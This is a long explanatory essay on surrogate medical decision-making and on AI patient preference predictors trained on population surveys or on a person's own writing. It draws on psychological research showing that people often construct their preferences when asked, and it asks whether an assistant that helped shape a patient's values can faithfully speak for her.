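# Can an AI speak for a person whose values it helped to form?

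## What does it mean to decide for someone else?

Surrogate decision-making means choosing on behalf of a person who cannot choose, or who has handed the choice over. It is most developed in medicine. Doctors ordinarily need a patient's agreement before they treat, and a patient who understands the situation may refuse even life-saving treatment. A patient in a coma or with advanced dementia can neither agree nor refuse, so a surrogate, usually a relative or close friend, has to decide for them. Ethicists and lawyers have worked out what a surrogate should aim at. Developers now want software to take on part of this role, so the same standards are the natural place to start in judging the software.

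### Capacity

A patient needs a surrogate only if they lack decision-making capacity. Fogal and Schwan (2023), in *Ditching decision-making capacity*, describe the standard account, on which capacity consists of the abilities to understand the relevant information, appreciate one's own condition and situation, reason about the options, and communicate a choice. Each ability comes in degrees, but for any given decision the patient either has capacity or lacks it. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which governs England and Wales, has a similar test, based on whether a person can understand, retain, and use or weigh the relevant information, and communicate their decision. The Act also requires everyone to presume that a person has capacity until someone establishes that they lack it, and an unwise decision is not enough to establish that.

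A patient has capacity for a particular decision at a particular time, so the same patient can have it for one choice and lack it for another. Someone who is drowsy and confused after surgery may be able to choose between two mild painkillers but not between a life-prolonging treatment that brings heavy suffering and a gentler one that shortens life. The second choice is harder to think through, and doctors also demand more of a patient when the stakes are higher. Fogal and Schwan find this sensitivity to risk peculiar. They would drop the concept of capacity because they think it obscures the ethical reasons for or against letting a patient decide. Clinicians still rely on it almost everywhere, and incapacity is common. A meta-analysis that Fogal and Schwan cite found it in 2.8% of healthy elderly adults, 26% of medical inpatients and 44% of nursing home residents.

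### Directives, substituted judgment and best interests

People can prepare for incapacity by leaving an advance directive, meaning instructions about future care that they give while still able to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* distinguishes directives that merely name a surrogate from "living wills" that guide the surrogate's choices. With the first kind, if a woman signs a form naming her brother and later has a stroke and cannot speak, he decides for her. If a patient has named nobody, the American Medical Association (AMA) code of ethics tells US doctors to turn to a family member or someone else close to the patient.

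On the usual view, the brother should base his decision on sources ranked in order of priority, starting with a substantive directive. In such a directive, a man might write that he does not want his life prolonged in a persistent vegetative state, a condition in which a patient has periods of wakefulness but no awareness. If an accident leaves him in that state, his surrogate should have the treatment stopped. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock held that the document is more than good evidence of what he would choose. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) quotes a passage in which they call directives "performative", meaning that the patient makes a decision by writing one, much as a person who signs a contract does more than describe an intention.

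Most people never write an advance directive, and those who do often leave one too vague for the choice that comes up. The surrogate then turns to substituted judgment, which means choosing what the person would have chosen if able. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) opens with such a case. S, a married woman of 26, suffers a cardiac arrest at home. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted. Under substituted judgment, their own wishes for her don't count. The American Medical Association directs surrogates to consider the patient's recorded preferences, her views about how life should be lived, how she constructed her life story, and her attitudes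 to sickness and suffering.

Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026) point out in *Paediatric Preference Prediction* that substituted judgment has two parts. The first is a counterfactual question about what the person would have decided in these circumstances if her capacity were intact. The second is a moral claim that the surrogate ought to follow the answer. Someone can answer the question and still reject the claim, for instance by holding that the family's well-being should count too. A machine that predicts choices addresses only the counterfactual question.

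Surrogates cannot always reconstruct what a patient would have decided. A two-year-old who needs a heart transplant has never been able to make such a decision, so her parents and doctors use the best interests standard and choose what is best for her overall. They weigh the pain of the operation, the likely benefit, any lasting impairment and the quality of life she would experience. Surrogates have tended to apply this standard generically, by asking what a reasonable person would want, but the idea of a person's good doesn't require that. An older child who can't weigh a complex treatment may still love dancing, and a choice that ignores this serves her badly. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) note in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* that a patient's preferences carry weight both when surrogates reconstruct her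 decision and when they judge her best interests.

The order reflects the view that respect for a person's autonomy ranks above concern for their welfare. Not every legal system uses this order. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, every decision made for a person without capacity must be in their best interests, but whoever decides must consider the person's past and present wishes, any relevant written statement, and the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence the person's own decision. Substituted judgment is therefore part of assessing best interests. A separate part of the Act deals with advance decisions to refuse treatment.

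### Preferences and values, faithfulness and legitimacy

"What she would have wanted" can refer to a person's preferences or to her values. A preference is a ranking of one option over another in a particular choice. A value is a lasting concern that a person treats as a reason for preferring some things to others. The AMA's *Advance Care Planning* (2022) encourages people to express both the values that should govern their care and any preferences about specific interventions.

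*The crucial medical question that AI can't ever answer* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), written by a group of physicians, describes a case that shows the difference between a preference and the values behind it. An AI symptom checker flagged a retired teacher's irregular heart rhythm and favoured an invasive procedure. By talking with the patient, the doctors learned that the patient cared most about avoiding a long recovery and staying well enough to visit grandchildren. Medication with monitoring suited those goals better. The patient preferred medication because of the value they placed on mobility and family, but if the procedure had offered a quicker recovery, the same values might have favoured it. Similarly, someone who values independence might refuse to live permanently on a machine but readily accept a week on one. A surrogate who knows only a patient's preference therefore has little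 to go on when the options change, while one who knows the patient's values can still work out what the patient would want, though with some risk of error.

Whether representation is faithful (it matches what the person values) is also separate from whether it is legitimate (it comes from someone or something with the right to speak for them). A neighbour of thirty years might predict a patient's every choice and have no standing to make any of them, while the daughter the patient appointed may guess badly and still be the one the doctors must ask. The legal definition of agency (one party acting for another), which *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) reproduces, requires one person to consent to another acting on their behalf and under their control, and the other to agree to do so. The definition doesn't mention accuracy, but accuracy still matters in practice, since the AMA tells doctors to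 consult an ethics committee or similar body when a surrogate's decision is clearly not what the patient would have decided.

### AI surrogates

An AI surrogate is a system that makes or recommends decisions for a person who cannot decide or has delegated the decision. In medicine, preference predictors estimate a patient's treatment choice from survey data on similar people (the P3) or from the patient's own records and writing (the P4). In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) had people train an AI proxy for their own resuscitation decisions. Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, reported that no such system was yet in clinical use. Personal agents, however, already act for people who can decide for themselves. *Delegation Rights* (2026) describes agents that work inside a user's accounts, where they compare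 alternatives, fill in forms and draft messages on authority derived from the user. These include agents that shop or negotiate prices. Their instructions are often vague, which leaves them considerable discretion, as *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) notes. Mistakes about an incapacitated patient's values are much harder to catch than a shopping agent's mistakes, because the patient can do nothing comparable to sending back the wrong shoes and revoking the agent's access.

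### The case of Ruth

Suppose Ruth, who is 68 and seriously ill, discusses her illness with an AI assistant every week for two years. Over that time she comes to say that independence matters more to her than extra months of life, though her older emails suggest the opposite. She then loses the capacity to make her own medical decisions. She has left no advance directive, so her doctors ask the assistant whether she would want a ventilator.

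With no directive, the doctors are looking for a substituted judgment, and the evidence conflicts. A predictor trained on the emails might well answer yes, but it might also make what Ahmad calls the "frozen self" error, presenting outdated values as current ones. The conversations are more recent, which would normally make them the better guide, but the assistant's questions and phrasing may have influenced what Ruth concluded. Nobody can check with her. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) add in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that even a patient who recovers cannot confirm what she would have wanted, because what she says afterwards may differ from what she would have said before.

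The difficulty can be put as an argument:

1. Faithful representation needs values that the representative's account can match or miss.
2. Some of Ruth's values, including the priority she gives to independence, arose in her exchange with the assistant.
3. For those values, the match between what Ruth values and what the assistant reports is partly the assistant's own work.
4. A match of that kind is no evidence of faithfulness.
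5. So the assistant cannot claim to represent Ruth on those values.

All four premises are open to dispute, and so is the step to the conclusion.

Premise 1 assumes that representing someone means matching a view she already holds. Wilkinson and colleagues report the criticism that people often cannot tell how they will decide until they are in the situation, and that their preferences may develop in response to events. If Ruth had no settled view about ventilators, there was nothing for a surrogate, human or artificial, to match. One could conclude that nobody can represent her on the question, or that representing her means something other than matching, perhaps extending her reasoning in a way she would accept. If the second conclusion is right, premise 1 is false.

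Premise 2 is a factual claim, and the case as described does not establish it. A value can "arise in" a conversation because the conversation produced it, or because the person first put it into words there. Psychologists have studied how far people construct preferences while being questioned, but there is little evidence to go on in any one person's case. Ruth may have written the emails to reassure her family, or when serious illness was still hypothetical. Two years of illness might have led her to the same view without any assistant. To know, we would have to compare Ruth with a version of her who never had the conversations.

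Someone who grants that the assistant contributed can still ask how much. In premise 3, "partly the assistant's own work" covers both a leading question repeated every week and an open question that Ruth went away and thought about for a month, doing some of the work herself. Premise 4 looks plausible for the leading question but much less so for the open one.

The argument depends most on premise 4. In its support, a match is evidence of faithfulness only if it is more likely when the representation is faithful than when it is not. If the conversations would have brought Ruth and the assistant into agreement whatever she cared about at the start, their agreement is not evidence that the assistant represents her faithfully. The objection is that the origin of a value does not settle whether a person holds it. A teacher who taught a pupil French can truthfully report that the pupil speaks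 French, and her having taught him does not make the report less reliable. If Ruth did put independence first on the day she lost capacity, the assistant's report is correct, and on a plain reading of "faithful" nothing more is needed. Defenders of premise 4 must say what more they require, presumably that the value be Ruth's own in some stronger sense than her currently having it. They must also say whether a daughter who had talked with Ruth every week, and influenced her just as much, would fail the same test.

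The step from 4 to 5 moves from a claim about evidence to a claim about entitlement. Even if the assistant's own agreement with Ruth proves nothing, other evidence, such as remarks she made to a friend, might support the same answer. The assistant's claim to speak for her might also rest on something other than accuracy. If Ruth, while capable, had read the assistant's summary of her views, corrected it and told her doctors to follow it, they would have had a decision of hers to respect as well as a prediction. This is Buchanan and Brock's point about directives. A defender of the argument can reply that she would have given that instruction after two years of the same conversations.

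## Do people have values before they are asked?

Premise 1 of the argument about Ruth assumes that she already held views which the assistant could match or fail to match. Psychologists and economists have argued for decades about whether people generally hold such views before they are asked. Economists have traditionally assumed that a person has a complete ranking of the options and reveals it by choosing. Others think that people often have no ranking until someone asks for one, and then construct it from whatever the question brings to mind. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), illustrates the disagreement with a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic reviews two decades of experiments and sides with the third umpire, concluding that people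 often form their preferences only when asked for them.

Researchers can test between these views by asking for the same preference in two ways. If a bag of flour is heavier than a bag of sugar on a pan balance, it should also be heavier on a kitchen scale. Theories of rational choice similarly require that a person's ranking of two options not depend on the method used to elicit it, a condition called procedure invariance.

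### Preference reversal

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed that people violate this condition in a predictable direction. They paired a bet that was very likely to win a modest amount with one that was less likely to win a large amount. Participants chose the bet they would rather play from each pair, and later priced each bet separately.

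Lichtenstein and Slovic made available a transcript of an interview in which a student compared two bets. Bet A offered 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points and 25 of losing 150. Bet B offered 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points and one of losing 100. Both paid about 385 points on average. The student said three times that he would rather play B, but when he named the lowest price at which he would sell each bet, his final price was higher for A (550 points) than for B (400).

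A trader could exploit him. She sells him A for 550 points, the amount he says it is worth. He prefers B, so he swaps A for it. She then buys B back for 400. He has lost 150 points without playing either bet, and she can repeat the trades.

In the first experiment, 173 students made imaginary choices between a safer and a riskier bet and set a selling price for each. Every time they chose the safer bet, 127 of them priced the riskier one higher. The students rated their preferences just as strongly when they made such reversals, so they were not indifferent between the bets. Reversals were less common when people named buying prices, which are generally lower. Reversals also occurred when 14 students, after careful individual instruction, played for real money.

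Random error can't account for the results. Suppose that a fraction *p* of answers reflect a true preference for the safer bet, that *p* is the same for choosing and pricing, and that people sometimes report the opposite of what they prefer, with one error rate for each task. Then the error rates cancel out, and

$$p(1-p) = \frac{ad - bc}{(a+d)-(b+c)}$$

where *a* is the share of answers that favour the safer bet in both tasks, *d* the share that favour the riskier bet in both, *b* the share that choose the safer bet but price the riskier one higher, and *c* the share that do the opposite. In the first experiment *a* was 8.5%, *b* 42.5%, *c* 3.1% and *d* 45.9%, which makes the right-hand side about 0.29. But *p*(1 − *p*) can never exceed 0.25, so no value of *p* fits. The other two experiments also gave impossible values.

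Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and focuses more on the odds. Slovic describes later work that supports this. When researchers replaced the money prizes with things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, so that prize and price were no longer both in dollars, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. In another experiment, overpricing of the riskier bet accounted for nearly two-thirds of the reversals.

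Economists tried hard to get rid of the effect. David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible flaws in the psychologists' experiments, including that participants might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They controlled for these and still found reversals. Gamblers playing with their own chips in a Las Vegas casino showed the pattern too. In one typical pair of bets, 87% of those who chose the safer bet asked a higher price for the riskier one.

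Slovic also reports this effect outside gambling, in a choice that involves lives. When people chose between two highway safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Slovic's explanation is that people look for a good reason when they choose, and "it saves more lives" is an excellent one, while filling in a number makes them trade lives against money explicitly. Few people would deny that both lives and money matter, but the weight they gave each varied with the method.

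### Explaining a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) give some reason to doubt that a surrogate can avoid this problem by asking people for their reasons as well as their choices. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, they showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen picture and asked for an explanation. In three of the fifteen rounds, he used a card trick to hand over the other picture.

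Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including people who later said they had noticed something, the researchers put detection at no more than 26%. Detection did not depend on whether the two faces looked alike. Most participants explained a choice they had not made, and independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the genuine ones. Some people cited features found only in the face they had rejected. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

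The experiment shows that people can make up a fluent, sincere reason after the fact to fit whatever they believe they chose. So if Ruth gave her assistant good reasons for putting independence first, those reasons are weaker evidence of what led her there than they seem. The experiment doesn't show that participants had no preference when they pointed at a face. They may have had one and lost track of it, and a few of their explanations fit only the original choice. They also had little at stake in choosing between photographs of strangers.

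### Choices about the end of life

People might have firmer views about dying than about bets or faces. But their views might also be less firm, because they rarely make decisions about life support and get little chance to learn whether a choice served them well.

Advance directives offer a direct test, because the designer of a form can tick an option in advance and leave patients free to change it. Kressel and Chapman (2007) tried this with college students and hypothetical living wills in *The Default Effect in End-of-Life Medical Treatment Preferences*. Kressel, Chapman and Leventhal (2007) mailed older patients one of three versions of a directive in *The Influence of Default Options on the Expression of End-of-Life Treatment Preferences*. In both studies, people were more likely to refuse life-sustaining treatment when refusal was the default than when they had to opt for it.

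Those directives had no legal force, but Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues used real ones in *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals* (2013). They recruited 132 outpatients with incurable lung and chest diseases and randomly gave each patient one of three forms. One form had comfort-oriented care already marked, another had life extension marked, and the third had nothing marked. All three offered the same options. The same group ran a larger trial, *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020), with 515 seriously ill patients from 20 clinics. The table gives the share of patients who chose comfort-oriented care, among those who completed a directive.

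| Trial | Comfort marked | Nothing marked | Life extension marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern and colleagues | 77% | 61% | 43% |
| *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* | 63.5% | 49.5% | 37.5% |

Halpern and colleagues conclude that many seriously ill patients lack deep-seated preferences about end-of-life care. That seems right for some patients, but the figures suggest that most had a preference that held even when the form had marked a different option. In the smaller trial, when life extension was already marked, about 43% crossed it out and chose comfort. When comfort was already marked, about 23% did not choose it. If no patient rejected an option merely because the form had marked it, the remaining third or so went along with the form. In the larger trial, this group was about a quarter. These are rough estimates, partly because many patients never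 returned a form (only 264 did in the larger trial).

After patients returned their forms in the smaller trial, an investigator telephoned them, explained the defaults, read their answers back and offered to change them. Of 95 patients, two asked to reconsider, and neither changed a choice about care. Halpern and colleagues take this as further evidence that the preferences were not deeply held, since people were content to be guided. It could equally mean that the patients had thought about their answers and now agreed with them. It could also be inertia again, because a completed directive needed the signatures of two witnesses or a notary, so leaving it alone was much easier. We can't tell from the telephone call which explanation is right, though the answer matters a great deal to whether a surrogate should follow the form.

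More thought does not obviously produce different answers either. In *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support*, a randomised trial with seriously ill hospital patients, researchers encouraged some patients to deliberate about life-sustaining treatment in four scenarios and made others answer intuitively. The two groups expressed similar preferences. If patients had been inventing their answers, deliberation might have changed them. The result fits better with patients having at least a rough leaning that they could report quickly, though a default option might still have changed it.

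Another way to look for stored preferences is to ask the same people again months later. Catherine Auriemma and colleagues reviewed studies that did this and found that, in most of them, most patients' end-of-life preferences stayed the same. Preferences were more stable among seriously ill people than among healthier older adults, and among people who had engaged in advance care planning than among those who hadn't. This stability is some evidence of stored preferences, but people who construct an answer in the same way from the same materials will also give the same answer each time. For example, a form with the same layout could lead someone to choose the same default twice.

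People also often misremember what they used to want. Stefanie Sharman and colleagues interviewed older adults about life-sustaining treatments twice, a year apart. Most of those whose decisions had changed wrongly remembered making their current decision the first time. This undermines the common assumption that patients will realise when their directives are out of date and write new ones. Similarly, if Ruth had assured her doctors that she had always put independence first, they would have learned what she thought at that moment but little about what she had thought in the past.

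A surrogate can still make better use of a directive by considering how the person filled it in. A patient who crossed out a pre-marked option has given stronger evidence of a preference than one who left it in place. Consistent with this, Cloughesy's study of end-of-life preferences, *Choices Influenced by Defaults Are More Likely to be Overridden* (2023), found that the odds of an override were 1.5 times as high for a comfort-care choice that agreed with the form's default as for one on a standard form.

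### What might lie underneath

Plott, whose own experiments had failed to remove preference reversals, later proposed that people do have consistent preferences but have to discover them. Under his "discovered preference hypothesis", preference reversals result from inexperience. He suggested that people's first responses to an unfamiliar task are impulsive and confused, but that with practice, feedback and real incentives, they learn what they want and begin to choose accordingly.

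The best evidence for Plott comes from market experiments that Slovic reports, in which reversals disappeared after repeated trading with feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But such penalties would make people consistent even if they had no prior ranking to discover. To show discovery, an experimenter would need to train similar people in different ways and find that the type of training made no difference to their final rankings. The interviews in Lichtenstein and Slovic's third experiment also do not settle whether people discover a ranking or form one. Of the eleven participants confronted with their reversals, six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three more did so after seeing how a trader could repeatedly take their points. The other two refused, insisting that their original answers were how they felt.

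Even if Plott is right, his hypothesis offers limited help here, because people die only once and can't discover their preferences about dying through practice and feedback. A patient might have a preference about ventilation, in Plott's sense, that neither she nor anyone else has discovered by the time she loses capacity.

Itamar Simonson, a marketing scholar, argues that people have a different kind of prior preference, an inherent disposition that lies dormant until they encounter the right object. Someone who has never tasted mango may be disposed to love it. If asked about mangoes beforehand, she would make up an answer on the spot, but her liking for the fruit when she finally tries it owes little to the question. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from unstable answers that nothing in the person is stable. It applies somewhat less directly to medicine, because an inherent preference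 concerns how a patient would find life on a ventilator once she experienced it, while substituted judgment concerns what she would have decided. She might firmly refuse a life that she would in fact have come to tolerate.

A third reply is that people do construct their preferences, but from something more basic. *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, 2006) points out that nobody can know what they want in every possible situation, so people have to derive specific preferences from more basic values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea into a criticism of AI systems that treat human preferences as the basic thing to learn. It argues that a preference gives very little information because it leaves out the person's reasons. Those reasons involve concepts such as honesty, beauty or health, which both describe a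 thing and evaluate it.

They model a decision in three stages:

1. The person *evaluates* the options separately by each value that bears on them. Ruth might judge a ventilator good for staying alive and bad for independence.
2. She *commensurates*, meaning that she weighs these judgements against one another to reach an overall ranking, as far as she can.
3. She *decides* on the basis of that ranking.

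The second stage can fail. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone who cares about both security and freedom may find that neither option is better, but that they aren't equally good either. A small improvement to one option wouldn't settle the choice. People with such gaps in their preferences still have values and can state them clearly.

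This model explains the experiments well. A patient who cares about both comfort and survival has to weigh them when she fills in a directive, and if the balance is close or undefined, an option already marked on the form may be enough to decide it. The respondents in the highway study presumably valued both lives and money throughout, but weighed them against each other differently when choosing than when filling in a number.

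The three-stage model doesn't establish that values are more stable than the preferences people build from them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews psychological research on a small set of broad values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, that are relatively persistent and appear across cultures. The paper adds that every layer of what people want, including their values, changes over a lifetime. Such broad values also leave most medical choices open, so two people who both value security could reasonably disagree about a feeding tube.

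In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) want AI systems to distinguish enduring values from tastes, fads and the effects of social pressure. But they note that a questioner can learn whether a person values integrity only by asking about particular conflicts, such as those between truth and kindness, and must already have some idea which conflicts bear on integrity. So even asking about values directly is a form of elicitation, and someone has to choose the questions.

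### Is there a fact about what she would have wanted?

S is the young woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree. They all assume that the question of what she would have chosen has an answer and that the difficulty is finding it. Some philosophers doubt that the answer exists.

On a standard account of "would have" statements, we consider the situations in which the supposition is true, pick the one most like the actual situation, and ask what happens in it. For S, the supposition is that she is able to decide. But the most similar situation in which she has her full abilities may be one in which she never had the cardiac arrest, and there she would surely want to live. Her family instead wants to know what she would decide if she were briefly lucid, understood her condition and knew that she was about to return to it. Even this leaves open whether she has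 had an hour or a month to think, whether she is frightened, and whether a doctor or her mother explains the options. Linus Broström, Mats Johansson and Morten Klemme Nielsen raise this as an objection to substituted judgment itself, because the standard does not determine what the surrogate should look for until someone specifies the imagined situation.

The default experiments give the objection some force. Suppose a patient in the trials would have chosen comfort on one form and life extension on another. If she had lost capacity before completing either, the question of what she would have chosen would have had no single answer, and neither more evidence about her nor a more accurate predictor could have supplied one.

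A defender of substituted judgment could reply that there is a right way to ask, perhaps in a calm conversation with full information and no defaults. This removes some of the arbitrariness, but probably not all of it, because a questioner has to mention something first. Halpern and colleagues note that people tend to pick whatever comes first, and even the form in their trial with no option marked listed comfort ahead of life extension.

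A more modest reply is that there is a fact about what a patient would have wanted if every reasonable way of asking would have produced the same answer. By the rough estimates above, that was true of most patients in the trials, at least as far as these forms tested it. On this view, the other patients' preferences did not settle the matter, and a surrogate would have to turn to their best interests or some other basis for deciding. The trials estimate the size of each group but don't identify its members, so a predictor that always returned an answer for S would conceal the possibility that her preferences did not settle the matter.

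The surrogate could also ask which decision fits what the patient cared about, which doesn't require knowing how she would have responded to a particular form on a particular day. The AMA's guidance already points to a patient's views about how life should be lived and to the way she constructed her life story. Sometimes two decisions will fit equally well. Either would then be faithful to her values, though neither could be called *the* choice she would have made.

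### Which values do people construct?

The case that people construct their preferences when asked is strongest for unfamiliar, rarely faced choices that set one thing they care about against another, such as decisions about life support. The case is weaker for preferences in general. Lichtenstein and Slovic matched their bets so that neither was clearly better, and many of Halpern's patients crossed out an answer they didn't want. None of these experiments tested whether people also construct the underlying concerns. A patient may well have cared for decades about both comfort and staying alive before she saw a form.

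Ruth's case falls between these. Her assistant probably didn't give her the idea that independence matters, and nothing in this research suggests that a few questions could do so. But she came to say that independence mattered *more than extra months of life*, which is a weighting of two values. That kind of weighting shifted when researchers changed how they asked about highway deaths. Her older emails might show her weighing the same two concerns differently.

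Ruth also had two years to reflect, which no participant in these experiments had. Repeated reflection might have turned a passing answer into a settled commitment. Her first few answers may also have largely settled her view. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which making a choice changed what people wanted afterwards, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. If Ruth was unsure when the conversations began, the assistant's early questions were most likely to influence her, and by the end she might have held the resulting view quite firmly.

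## How is an AI built to speak for a person, and how accurate is it?

A patient in a coma can't confirm or correct an AI surrogate's answers, so nearly all researchers who build these surrogates test them with people who still have capacity. They describe a hypothetical situation to someone, record what the person chooses, and see whether a relative or the software picks the same option. This method doesn't address whether the person had a view before anyone asked, but it does allow a direct comparison between software and relatives, whose poor results are a large part of why anyone proposed the software.

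### How accurate are relatives?

Surrogates predict a patient's choice correctly 68% of the time, according to the usual figure, which comes from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a systematic review of 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. In an example question from *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007), the patient imagines that a stroke has left them in a coma, dependent on a breathing machine and unlikely to wake. The patient says whether they would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped, and the surrogate separately guesses the patient's answer.

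In these studies, surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than the next of kin whom state rules would have assigned, and discussing treatment beforehand did not improve surrogates' accuracy. Several studies found that physicians were even less accurate. *I Wish I Knew* (2025) describes similar results among couples, and adds that discussion appears only to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know.

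Surrogates' 68% accuracy over all the scenarios is clearly better than chance, though Earp and colleagues describe them as only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically indicated. But chance is a low standard, because people's answers to these questions are often lopsided. In one national survey, 75% of American adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery, so guessing "no" for everyone would have been right 75% of the time.

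Shalowitz and colleagues wrote a rule that uses no information about the individual patient. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if the treatment offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and doesn't want it otherwise. They applied the rule to the scenarios from the earlier studies that gave enough information, and it was right in 78.5% of cases. Surrogates, who had known the patient for years, were right in 78.4% when answering the same questions.

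This result is limited because the scenarios tested were easier than the ones left out, and many gave no odds of recovery, so the researchers had to decide whether a description sounded hopeful or bleak. Two methods with the same score can also be wrong about different patients. A daughter might be the only one who knows that her father wants every possible treatment, while the rule might be right about patients whose relatives can't bear to let go. If so, combining the rule with relatives' judgment could be more accurate than using either alone.

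### Predicting from similar people

The rule was a crude forerunner of the Patient Preference Predictor, or P3, which the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014. Funer and Hempeler describe how it would work:

1. Researchers survey a large sample of the public. They ask about each person's age, gender, education, religion, health, attitudes and relevant experiences, and about which treatments the person would want in various hypothetical situations.
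2. They fit a statistical model that relates the characteristics to the treatment choices.
3. When a patient loses capacity, a clinician enters the patient's characteristics and medical situation.
4. The model returns a probability that the patient would want the treatment.

Shalowitz and colleagues imagine a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. If the data showed that 90% of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics in that situation, his doctors would have strong evidence that he would refuse them too.

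The method has a built-in limit. Let *p* be the share of people with a given set of characteristics who want the treatment. The best available guess for any one of them is whatever the majority wants, and the chance that it is right is

$$\max(p,\ 1-p)$$

With the pneumonia patient, that is 90%. If similar people divide 55 to 45, it is 55%, and surveying more of them won't raise it. Only finding other characteristics that separate those who want the treatment from those who don't will. *Patient preferences vary widely with clues by age and sex* (2026), an epocrates clinical summary of a large recent survey, suggests that demographic patterns are consistent enough to help a doctor start a conversation about preferences, but that preferences vary too much for the doctor to skip the conversation.

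A probability is still more useful to a surrogate than a bare yes or no, because a surrogate who sees 55% knows not to rely on it. But it doesn't show why the prediction is uncertain. A P3 would return the same even split whether half of the similar people firmly want tube feeding and half firmly don't, or most of them have no settled view.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first machine-learning version. The researchers used answers from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older people to predict whether someone would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart or breathing stopped. They trained one model on demographic data, another on information likely to be in a patient's electronic health record, and a third on richer information about the person's preferences. They tested each by five-fold cross-validation, which means splitting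 the participants into five groups, training on four and predicting the fifth, and repeating this until each group has been predicted once. Accuracy reached 70.6%, and all three models predicted CPR preferences more accurately than the participants' own partners did.

That is about level with the 68% for surrogates in general, but it is again more useful to compare it with a guess that ignores the individual. *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life*, an analysis of the same Swiss survey, reports that 58.6% of respondents wanted CPR. Another analysis, weighted to represent the population, found 65.2%. The samples differ slightly from the predictor's, so the comparison is rough, but software that answered "yes" for everyone would probably have scored around 60 or 65%. Using information about individuals therefore added perhaps 5 to 12 percentage points to the best model's accuracy.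 That is a real gain, and evidently more than the partners managed, but most of the 70.6% comes from knowing what older Swiss people generally want.

The weighted analysis, *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, also raises doubts about the answers the models learned to predict. Only 9.3% of respondents knew that a 70-year-old who receives CPR outside hospital is very unlikely to survive until discharge. Those who knew were about 18 percentage points more likely to refuse it. Substituted judgment means choosing what the patient would choose if able, and being able includes understanding the relevant information. A prediction that someone wants CPR can therefore count as correct even when that person would have refused it had they known the odds.

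### Training on a person's own words

Earp and colleagues designed the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, for people who are not like their demographic group. It would be a large language model, already trained on an enormous body of general text, then fine-tuned, or trained further, on a smaller collection written by or about a single person. Doctors and relatives could question this "digital psychological twin" about a treatment.

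The collection could include emails, blog posts, social media activity, health records and transcripts of conversations with doctors. The person could also answer questionnaires about hypothetical treatments, or play a game that poses difficult trade-offs. If there was too little of this material after the patient lost capacity, relatives could add what they knew. A developer could combine the P4 with the P3 by starting from a model trained on population surveys. The personal material would then adjust a prediction based on similar people.

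Earp and colleagues want the P4 to predict both which treatment a patient would choose and how the patient would like others to make the decision, for instance how much say the family should have. They also want it to predict how strong and certain each preference is. Someone might mildly prefer to refuse a ventilator but care a great deal that her husband has the final word.

Developers would have to decide how much each source counts. One simple way is to train the model many times on medical questionnaires, for example, and only once or twice on shopping history. In Ruth's case, this choice could determine the answer, because training more on her older emails would tilt the prediction towards them, and the same is true of her later conversations.

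When Earp and colleagues returned to the proposal in 2026, nobody had completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. They had earlier relied on indirect evidence. One team had fine-tuned a model on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings, and its answers to new questions were convincingly similar to his. But imitating how a philosopher argues is a different task from predicting whether he would want a feeding tube. Most people also leave far less writing than Dennett did, and little of it is about medicine.

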